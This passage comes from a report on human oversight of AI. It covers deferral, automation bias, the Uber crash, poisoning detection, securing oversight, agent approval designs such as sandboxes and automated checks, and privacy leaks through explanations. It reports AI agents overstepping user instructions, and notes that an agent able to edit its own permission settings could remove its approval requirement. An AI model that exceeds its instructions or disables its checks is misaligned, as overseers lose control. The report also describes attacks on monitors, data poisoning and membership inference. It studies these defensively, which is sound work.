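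Hearing about the recession might instead make reviewers more careful, so that they catch more than 40%. The lender can't tell whether this would happen from results in ordinary months. It would have to test its reviewers on applications from an earlier downturn, where it knows which borrowers defaulted.

### Deferring uncertain cases

If no audit shows where the errors are, the lender could let the system choose which cases people see. Under deferral, the system passes selected cases to a person instead of deciding them itself. In the simplest version, the system gives each case a confidence score, the lender chooses a cut-off, and staff receive every case below it. The lender could also keep the system's proposed decisions and have people review only the uncertain ones.

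Suppose the 1,000 least certain applications contain 250 of the 500 errors. Reviewers who see only these applications correct 100 errors and reverse about 23 right decisions, leaving about 423 wrong decisions. In this group, one in four proposed decisions is wrong, so the reviewers could reverse up to 13% of the right ones before doing net harm. Among the other 9,000 applications, fewer than 3% of the decisions are wrong. Reviewing those as well would correct another 100 errors but reverse about 263 right decisions.

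If staff decide the 1,000 uncertain cases without seeing a proposed decision, only their own accuracy matters. The system would have got 750 of them right, so staff need to be right more than 75% of the time to improve on it, and about 83% to match the 423.

A cut-off based on confidence sends cases to staff based only on how likely the system is to be wrong, not on whether a person would do better. Suppose the system has a 70% chance of being right about a recent graduate, and staff have a 60% chance. For a farmer with seasonal income, the system has an 85% chance and staff, who know the local farms, have a 95% chance. A cut-off at 80% would send the graduate's case to staff and leave the farmer's to the system, so each case would be decided by whichever is more likely to get it wrong.

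Learning to defer is a family of machine learning methods that takes the person's strengths into account. A basic version would work like this at the lender:

1. Staff decide a set of past applications without seeing the system's output, and the lender records which decisions were right.
2. A model learns to predict from an application how likely staff are to be right about it.
3. For each new application, the lender's software compares this prediction with the system's own chance of being right.
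4. Staff receive the application if their expected advantage is large enough to justify their time.

More elaborate methods train the decision system and the deferral rule together. The system can then specialise in the cases it will decide itself, but it does worse on those it will pass to a human.

The main obstacle is collecting the data. The lender has to pay staff to decide applications that the system could have decided, and it rarely learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Staff also differ from one another, and their accuracy changes with experience and workload. A rule fitted to last year's team could send this year's team the wrong cases. People may also do worse when every file is hard than they did on the mixed files in the training set.

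### When confidence scores fail

A rise in interest rates could cause the lender's system to make wrong predictions with high confidence, because its confidence scores reflect patterns in old data. Suppose that 97% of applicants with steady jobs and large variable-rate mortgages used to repay their loans. After the rise, many such people can no longer afford the repayments, but their applications look the same as before, so the system approves them with the same confidence.

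An alert for unusual inputs would not detect this kind of shift, because the inputs are not unusual. It is more useful when the applicants change, for example if the lender opens a branch in a farming district. Even then, a system can assign high confidence to an unfamiliar case because its recorded features resemble those of a familiar one.

The same weakness affects systems that control when a case goes to a person. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, which the UK's National Health Service offered to patients. In 2018 England's health regulator raised concerns that the checker had failed to detect serious conditions, including heart attacks. If a tool misses the signs of a heart attack, it may not refer the patient to a doctor.

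If the confidence scores failed, the lender would have a case against reviewing only uncertain applications. Suppose the recession adds 1,000 errors, all among the 9,000 applications the system is confident about.

| Wrong decisions per month | No review | Review of all applications | Review of the 1,000 least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 500 | 585 | 423 |
| Recession that the confidence scores miss | 1,500 | 1,155 | 1,423 |

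Selective review is the best policy in ordinary conditions, but in the recession it helps far less than reviewing everything. The lender therefore needs a way to tell which conditions it faces.

Reviewers could also check a random sample of the confident decisions. If they checked 200 a month, they would reverse about 8 in ordinary conditions and about 16 in the recession. A single month with 16 reversals could be chance, but it would justify checking a larger sample. At ten minutes per file, the 200 checks would take about 33 hours. The checks only work if reviewers can recognise the new errors, so the lender should also watch for borrowers who miss their first few payments.

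### Automation bias and shared mistakes

The claim that people make different mistakes from the system applies when people judge cases on their own. Once they see the system's answer, automation bias can lead them to repeat its mistakes.

The EDPS illustrated this with a mammogram study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which measured how strong the effect can be. In the study, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI system, but they controlled which suggestions were right. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

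Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience gave some protection, but even this group was wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The figures don't show how radiologists performed alone, so part of the gap may be because right suggestions improved their accuracy.

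The break-even rule offers a way to check whether these radiologists would have improved on the suggestions. In the last 40 mammograms, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The table uses the share of wrong suggestions that each group corrected as *d* and the share of right suggestions that it changed as *f*.

| Radiologists | Corrected wrong suggestions (d) | Changed right suggestions (f) | Highest f that breaks even |
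|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 8.5% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 24.8% | 18.7% | 10.6% |
| Very experienced (5) | 45.5% | 17.7% | 19.5% |

By this rough calculation, only the very experienced group would have reduced errors, and not by much. That group had only five people, so the reduction could easily be due to chance. The other two groups accepted most of the wrong suggestions and changed nearly a fifth of the right ones, which shows that reviewers can defer too much and too little at the same time.

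The inexperienced group had some reason to defer to the AI. They gave its accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Someone with those beliefs should usually accept the AI's suggestion. The experiment encouraged deference by starting with ten correct suggestions, but a real system that works well for its first few months would too.

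RSNA reports that average reading time also fell over the session. The radiologists may have been checking less, or just getting used to the software. Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is, teaching them how it works and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment did not test these measures, and in the mole experiment a confidence score did little to protect lay people from wrong predictions.

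Keeping the human's judgment separate from the system's, as in the Swedish screening trial that Buijsman describes, is a more direct way to stop them from repeating each other's mistakes. This suits screening because a second test can settle a disagreement. The lender has no such test for whether someone will repay a loan, so it would still need a rule for choosing between its staff's judgment and its system's.

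### Watching for rare failures

Unlike reviewers who work through files one by one, people who monitor a system that runs by itself may have nothing to do for hours and then have to act within seconds.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, summarised the research on this problem and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Researchers have found automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants. It is worse in complex tasks. People are also worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so those monitoring a more reliable system tend to be less alert.

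Review is therefore harder to justify when a system is more accurate. If the lender's system made only 5 errors in 10,000 decisions, reviewers who caught 40% of them would correct two, and would do net harm if they wrongly overturned more than two correct decisions. They would probably also catch fewer than 40%, because the errors would be so rare.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the underlying problem. As the EDPS recounts, she observed that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also pointed out that operators are left with an arbitrary collection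 of jobs that designers did not know how to automate.

Bainbridge's argument applies best to fast processes that no person could recalculate, and less well to outputs that are easy to check, such as the path through a maze or the income on a payslip. The lender's reviewers can check income, but when they judge the system's forecast of who will repay, they are in much the same position as the operator she describes.

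Operators may also lose the skill they need. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that people stay competent through practice, and that AI systems are taking over the work that used to provide it. A lawyer who has spent two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may no longer notice when a clause is missing. The article does not measure this loss of skill, but it cites flight simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the automation failed or prompted them wrongly, even though they could have checked other information. These errors are evidence of automation bias in pilots who had kept up their training, not of lost skill.

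The article recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. The lender could have its staff decide 100 applications a month with the system's output hidden. This would keep them in practice and provide data on how accurate they are on their own, which learning to defer requires.

### Handover in the 2018 Uber crash

Handover is the least ambitious level of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, but even it requires the person to know what is happening when the system fails. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how difficult that can be.

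Uber was testing an automated driving system in a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour (72 km/h) at night when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
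|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, but switches between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 3.9 | Still fails to predict the pedestrian's path as the car leaves a curve | Is still looking down, though an attentive driver could now see the pedestrian |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, and holds back hard braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
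| 0.2 | Does not brake hard, because braking can no longer prevent the crash | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. The system's designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

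Uber built in the one-second pause because the system sometimes detected false emergencies. The pause prevented needless hard braking and gave the operator a chance to take control. But with only about a second left, the operator could not avoid the collision. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The design therefore depended on the operator to spot the danger before the system did.

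The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised how Uber had managed the risk. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Earlier on the same trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without consequence.

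Uber had removed other safeguards. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing the operator. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so real performance might have been worse, but the braking would not have depended on anyone's attention.

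When Uber resumed testing self-driving cars in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and let its own system brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. These changes made the human fallback more reliable and made safety less dependent on it.

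One crash cannot show how often handover fails, and it is unusual for an operator to watch television at work. But the NTSB had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of partly automated cars. In one of them, in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla hit a white truck that the system had missed. The driver could have seen the truck, but he was relying on the system.

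Paying attention isn't always enough to prevent an accident. The EDPS also discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic stabiliser control sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The pilots could tell that something was wrong, but they had too little information and training and struggled to override the system. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

### Monitoring signals that need no explanation

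Overseers have more time to react if they can detect a problem before it affects individual decisions. They can monitor many useful signals without an explanation of what the system is doing. The lender could track its refusal rate, the average income on its applications, the number of decisions its reviewers reverse and the share of new borrowers who miss a payment. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate.

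In the University of Tartu doctoral thesis *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight*, Ottun (2025) tests a more unusual signal of data poisoning in networks of devices, such as delivery drones, that train a shared model. In federated learning, a common form of this training, each device trains on its own data and sends a coordinator an updated model instead of the data. This protects privacy but makes it hard to see that one device has been learning from bad images, perhaps because somebody smeared its camera.

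Ottun's method, AntiVenom, checks for poisoned data by measuring the device's workload, not by examining the images or the model. Poisoned data tends to force larger adjustments to the model during training, which changes the load on the processor. In a preliminary test, a small computer ran hotter and took longer to train the model as the share of poisoned data rose.

AntiVenom records measurements such as processor use, memory use and temperature while the device trains. It counts the abrupt changes in these measurements and divides the count by the training time to produce an index. It then compares the index with a baseline calculated from the same device when idle and when training on clean data. If the difference is large enough, a classifier may flag the device as poisoned, and a person can investigate.

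Ottun tested this on ten Raspberry Pi computers that were learning to sort photographs of litter. He poisoned between 5% and 30% of the data on one, four, seven or all ten of them by blurring images, covering parts of them, hiding data in them or giving them false labels. The shared model was right 73.6% of the time with clean data, but only 36.6% of the time when all ten devices had false labels on 30% of their images.

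In federated learning, the classifiers using only the index distinguished poisoned from clean training with an average accuracy of 76%. Adding information about the model's accuracy and errors raised the average to 80%, but gives up some of the advantage of not needing access to the model.

An accuracy of 76% may be enough to decide which devices to inspect first, but not to shut them down automatically. Suppose 10 devices in a fleet of 1,000 were poisoned, and the method classified 76% of both poisoned and clean devices correctly. It would flag about 8 poisoned devices and 238 clean ones. Operators could reduce the false alarms by waiting until a device had been flagged several times, if the errors were not the same each time. The method assumes that an attacker can't tamper with the measurements.

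Ottun also tried explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME, on poisoned images. They helped identify some of the manipulated images, but they needed much more computing power and some prior knowledge of the attack. An operator watching a large fleet could use the signal that needs less computing power to choose a few devices, then run the explanation tools only on those.

The signal can suggest that the training data has changed, but not how, or whether the change is harmful. It also would not help the lender in a recession if the system kept running without retraining, because the system would use the same amount of computation whether its decisions were right or wrong.

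## Securing the oversight process and the approval of agents' actions

Besides AntiVenom's measurements, attackers could tamper with the screen that displays a loan file, the log of past decisions or the button that stops the system. Overseers rely on these too, and if any of them fails or somebody interferes with it, the lender may believe that people are overseeing its system when they are not.

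In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that research has focused on whether oversight works and neglected whether it is secure. Most of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They analyse oversight as if it were software, mapping the data that passes between users, the AI system, overseers and managers, then looking for weak points.

### What needs protecting

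Ditz and colleagues treat each of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions of effective oversight as something to protect. An attacker could try to disable oversight by falsifying what overseers see, blocking their commands, or deceiving, threatening or bribing them. The table applies this to the lender.

| Condition | What the lender has to protect | Protective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Loan files, monitoring data and logs | Encrypted connections, intrusion detection, an inventory of the system's components |
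| Causal power | The override and stop controls, and the rules for using them | Encrypted commands, network management, limits on who can change the rules |
| Self-control | Reviewers' freedom to act on their own judgment | Training to recognise deception and resist pressure |
| Fitting intentions | Reviewers' motivation to reduce risk | Good working conditions, audits, anti-bribery rules |

The lender also needs access control, which limits what each person and program can do. An applicant should be able to submit a form but not open the reviewers' software. The AI system should have fewer rights than its overseers, because otherwise it could undo their interventions. Red teaming, in which an independent group acts as an attacker, can show whether these limits hold.

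Ditz and colleagues also recommend dividing power between several parties. In their example, eye doctors both use an AI system to diagnose retinal disease and oversee it. A doctor who reports that the system was wrong may have to admit to having accepted the wrong diagnosis, so somebody else should oversee the system too. The lender's reviewers have the same conflict of interest if nobody else checks the decisions they have approved.

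### What protection costs

Information that helps an overseer can also help someone exploit the system. For example, reviewers can use the audit finding that most of the lender's errors concern self-employed applicants to decide where to look, but a dishonest applicant could use it too. If the lender showed the finding only to its security staff, reviewers could not use it.

Ditz and colleagues mostly recommend more transparency, because people who know what a system contains are more likely to notice that someone has changed it. The lender can follow this advice without publishing everything, for example by telling reviewers which applications to check and giving the full audit only to the analyst. Reviewers would then have less information for judging unusual cases, and the analyst's account would need stronger protection.

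Strict security can also make the tools harder to use. Blocking every external device from connecting to the eye clinic's equipment would be the safest policy, but Ditz and colleagues warn that this could make the system unusable. They suggest a list of approved devices instead. Intrusion detection has another drawback, since software that monitors reviewers' accounts for misuse also records what the reviewers do.

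A stop control has to be quick to use but hard to misuse. Suppose the lender requires two managers to approve a stop. The system decides about 60 applications per working hour, so if the second manager takes two hours to respond, about 120 more people receive decisions from a faulty system. The lender could instead let any reviewer stop the system and require two people to restart it. A needless stop would delay some loans, which is usually less harmful than continuing to make bad decisions. This arrangement would not suit a self-driving car on a motorway, where an abrupt stop is dangerous.

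Overseers also need a way to confirm that the stop worked without relying on the system's reply. For example, they could check that no new decisions are going out. They must also be willing to use the control. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that nobody will press the red button if they expect to be penalized for it.

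### How frequent requests wear down attention

The lender's reviewers approve finished decisions. An AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps using tools such as email and file storage, can also ask for approval during the task. Suppose the lender uses an agent to request missing documents from applicants. The agent might ask staff for approval before opening a file, changing a record or writing to an applicant. If staff checked only the finished work, they would be too late to stop an email and might not notice that the agent had deleted something.

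Most of the evidence on approval requests comes from coding agents, which write and run software. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

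People who approve most requests are not necessarily careless. If 99 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they can object, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

A better test of human approval is to include a request that people ought to reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, which fits the research on people who watch reliable machines. Some of the drop may occur because testers who approve requests without reading them get through more of them.

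The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and used the results to justify changing it. The results are consistent with independent research, though. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

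The developers who knew about the risks were less careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Wu and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

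Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. A run of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness more than trust, and a developer could be wrong to treat it as evidence that the user would be happy with fewer checks.

There are three main ways to design the approval process, and each leaves different risks to human judgment.

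| Design | What people decide | Risks that depend on their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Whether to allow each request | Every harmful action, including one that looks harmless on its own |
| Containment, with approval at the boundary | Where to set the limits and whether to allow each exception | Limits that are too wide, and harmful requests to cross them |
| Automated check that escalates to a person | What the check should block, and what to do with escalated cases | Gaps in the rules, and unclear cases that reach a person |

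### Approving every action

People can judge an agent's request for approval only if it contains the right information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the request contained too little information. For example, a request may show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script will do.

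An agent's request for approval can be accurate and still leave out information the reviewer needs. Suppose a lender tells its agent to send an auditor only the monthly totals. The agent copies individual applicants' records into the report and, several steps later, asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are both as expected, so a member of staff who sees only this step has no reason to object.

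Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four ways of displaying such requests. They split 80 volunteers equally among the four displays and asked each person to judge six harmless and six unsafe requests. The fullest display quoted the user's original instruction, stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, and linked to the supporting evidence.

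| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds |

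Sensitivity (d′), calculated here from the approval rates, rises with each display, so the extra information helped people distinguish requests with a problem from those without, as well as making them more likely to object. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Neither of these two displays worked especially well when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

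Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, and each person judged only 12. Staff who saw one unsafe request in a thousand would probably miss a larger share of the unsafe ones. The fuller displays also take longer to review. If the lender's agent made 200 requests a day, staff would spend about 54 minutes on them with the short description and 111 minutes with the fullest display.

### Containment with approval at the boundary

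Containment puts technical limits on what an agent can reach or do, regardless of who approves its actions. Anthropic described the idea in May 2026 as controlling what an agent is able to do instead of supervising what it does. One method is a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer where the agent can work freely. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's example that an agent cannot leak passwords or other credentials from the sandbox if they never enter it.

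This protection does not depend on anyone's attention, and it reduces the number of requests. Anthropic introduced sandboxing for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and reported that it cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. The same reduction would cut the lender's 200 daily requests to 32. Staff could review all 32 with the fullest display in about 18 minutes, a third of the time 200 short descriptions would take.

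*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes this arrangement in a system for scientific computing. By default, the system's agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before submitting a computing job or changing files elsewhere in the user's home directory. The restriction covers those files partly because they include the settings that control the agent's own permissions, and an agent that could edit these without asking might remove the requirement to ask.

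Someone still has to set the limits on what an agent can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a sandbox helps only if people configure it correctly, and that "always allow" options give an agent more freedom without making this obvious. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can control much of a computer, or used a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic also calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

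Containment can fail even when specialists design it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures at the boundaries and along permitted outgoing connections led Anthropic to revise its designs. An agent can also do harm without crossing the boundary. If the lender's agent had permission to edit application records, it might overwrite a correct income figure. Keeping earlier versions of each record would let staff undo the error, but only if they noticed it.

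### An automated check that escalates to a person

The third design uses another AI model to review the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly like this:

1. The agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without a check.
2. A separate model compares most other actions with a set of rules and with what the user asked for.
3. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task.
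4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot influence it. Anthropic found that including the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the checking model worse at detecting actions that exceeded the user's instructions.

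In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they stopped. But these commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped, auto mode's check missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

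In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Someone at the lender might tell the agent to "tidy up the old applications", and the check might treat this as permission to delete them, whereas a careful person would ask what the instruction meant. Anthropic therefore says that auto mode is better than having no checks but may be worse than carefully reviewing every action.

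Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions that used manual approval and 2.4% of those that used auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Hossain and colleagues built an automated check that tracks where the information in each file came from. It detected 89.2% of violations in 120 test cases. When it could also block actions, it reduced the share of cases in which one agent acted unsafely from 43.3% to 5%. They designed the check to report "unknown" when evidence is missing, instead of treating the action as safe, and the version they tested also blocked those actions.

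If an automated check wrongly allows an action, the action goes ahead without anybody seeing it, and people can discover the mistake only afterwards, from its effects or from a log. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

When an automated check escalates to a user who has not followed the session, the user must work out what the agent was doing before deciding whether to let it continue. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

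The lender could combine the three designs by blocking the agent's access to applicants' bank details, using an automated check for routine changes to records, and requiring a person to approve every message that offers or refuses a loan. If the agent sent 20 such messages a day, reviewing each for five minutes would take staff less than two hours.

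## The personal data that overseers and explanations expose

Before staff at the lender approve a message refusing a loan, they may need to read the applicant's payslips, bank statements and debt records. Under the GDPR, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, must delete or anonymise the data when it no longer needs them, and must protect them against unauthorised access. Human review is still allowed, and in some cases people have a right to ask for it, but the lender has to justify what each overseer sees and how long it keeps the records.

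### What each kind of oversight needs

| Kind of oversight | Data the lender needs | How long it needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Case review | The full application, the supporting documents and the system's output | Until the decision is final and the time for challenging it has passed |
| System-level monitoring | Totals of refusals, reversals and missed payments, by region or type of job | Totals for years, individual records until someone has counted them |
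| Later investigation | Logs of what the system received and produced, which version was running and what the reviewer did | Until faults have had time to appear |

Case review requires the most detailed personal data. A reviewer who saw only the figures the system used could not have found the typing error in the earlier example, because the correct figure was in the employer's letter. Withholding the documents would protect the applicant's privacy but leave the reviewer with nothing to check the system's figures against.

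The lender can still reduce how many files people read. When its reviewers checked only the 1,000 applications from self-employed people, they read a tenth as many files and left 401 wrong decisions instead of 585. However, self-employed applicants then bear the whole loss of privacy, and the lender had to audit everyone's records to learn where the errors were.

An analyst can monitor the system using totals, but a person or program has to calculate them from individual records. To check the forecasts, the lender also has to link each decision to the borrower's repayments over the following years. The lender can replace names with codes in the analyst's data, but the data remain personal data in the lender's hands as long as it can match the codes to people. Checking whether the system treats groups equally may require still more sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity.

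### How long to keep the logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Banks keep the logs as part of the records they already hold under financial services law. For credit assessment, these duties and the rules on oversight will apply from 2 December 2027.

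The Act does not list what a credit-scoring log must contain. If the lender records only the application number, the system's version, the estimate and the decision, an investigator can see that refusals rose after an update but can't rerun a decision. If the lender copies every document into the log, it creates a second archive of bank statements that someone could steal. A reasonable compromise is to record the dozen or so values that the system used and leave the documents in the applicant's file.

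Six months may also be too short. Suppose borrowers who default typically do so after 14 months. A lender that deleted its logs after six months would learn that a forecast was wrong but couldn't find out why. Keeping every log for five years would solve this problem, but the lender would then hold financial data on thousands of people it had refused and no longer dealt with.

The lender could instead keep the logs of 500 randomly chosen applications a month for the longer period. At an error rate of 5%, these would include about 25 wrong decisions a month, enough to study common faults after a year or two. They would rarely help someone who complained late, because the lender would have only a one in 20 chance of still holding that person's log.

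### People who read conversations

In 2019, journalists reported that people working for Amazon, Google and Apple, many of them contractors, listened to recordings from voice assistants to check how accurately the software had interpreted speech. Some recordings contained private conversations because a device had switched on by accident. The reviews were ordinary quality control, but many users did not know that a person might hear them. Apple suspended its review programme and later made participation optional.

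People now type medical, legal and financial problems into AI assistants. Anthropic tells users that its Trust and Safety team may review any conversation with Claude flagged for violating its usage policy, and that only staff who need the data can see it. According to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a small number of authorised staff do this manual review in a secure environment.

In August 2025, Anthropic extended data retention to five years for consumers who let it train models on their data, according to Plushcap's summary of the announcement (2025). The change did not cover its commercial services. A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that Anthropic has since revised its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026, so the five-year period may no longer be current.

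Tamkin and colleagues give other reasons not to have people read everything. The work is repetitive, the content can be distressing, and users send millions of messages a day. An automated monitor can reduce how much people see. Staff using the monitor that looked for improper use of postcodes read the reasoning behind only 278 of the lender's 10,000 decisions, but 198 of those were false alarms. A more accurate monitor would therefore protect applicants' privacy and save staff time.

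### How explanations reveal training data

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether explanations expose the people whose records were used to train a model. They used membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership can be sensitive. If the lender had trained a model only on people in debt counselling, anyone who inferred that a neighbour's record was in the training data would learn that the neighbour had been in debt counselling.

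The risk arises because a model tends to make more confident predictions on records it was trained on, so slightly changing one of those records has little effect on its output. Some feature attributions measure this effect, and they tend to be smaller for training records than for new ones.

Half of the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows each model's accuracy on its training data, its accuracy on new data, and the result of the attack.

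| Data | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did attributions reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Images, 100 categories | 97% | 29% | No |
| Images, 10 categories | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

A large gap between the two accuracies is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has partly memorised its training data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 scoping review, identifies overfitting as a main cause of successful membership inference. In these tests, however, the image models also overfitted, but their attributions revealed little about membership because they varied so much from one image to another.

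The lender's system probably resembles the census model, since both use a few facts about each person to choose between two outcomes. If the lender's system doesn't overfit, attributions should pose little risk to past borrowers.

Counterfactual explanations may be riskier. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) describe an attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested on home-equity credit data. It identified 5.13% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records as training data. If half of the people an attacker checked were in the training data, about 84% of those flagged would be correctly identified. If only one in 100 were, the figure would be about 5%. In several tests with census and diabetes data, the same kind of attack did little better than chance.

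Studies of privacy attacks that use explanations can overstate how much the explanations help, because researchers often improve the attack at the same time. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing the same attack with and without the explanation. When Shokri and colleagues combined attributions with other information about the model's output, the attack did no better than with the most useful source alone.

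Explanations that show similar cases are a more obvious danger because they can reveal actual records. Shokri and colleagues studied a method that explains a decision by listing the training records that influenced it most. For some datasets, they could recover almost all of the training data. People from minorities were at high risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

The lender could tell its reviewers only that two of the ten most similar borrowers defaulted. This would protect those borrowers' privacy, but reviewers could no longer judge whether the borrowers were really comparable to the applicant.

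Simple models can also expose personal data. The scoping review cites research in which membership inference succeeded more often against interpretable models, such as decision trees, than against opaque ones. This is a drawback of the simple models that the EDPS favours for credit scoring, but a lender can reduce the risk by avoiding overfitting.

### The person whose case the system explains

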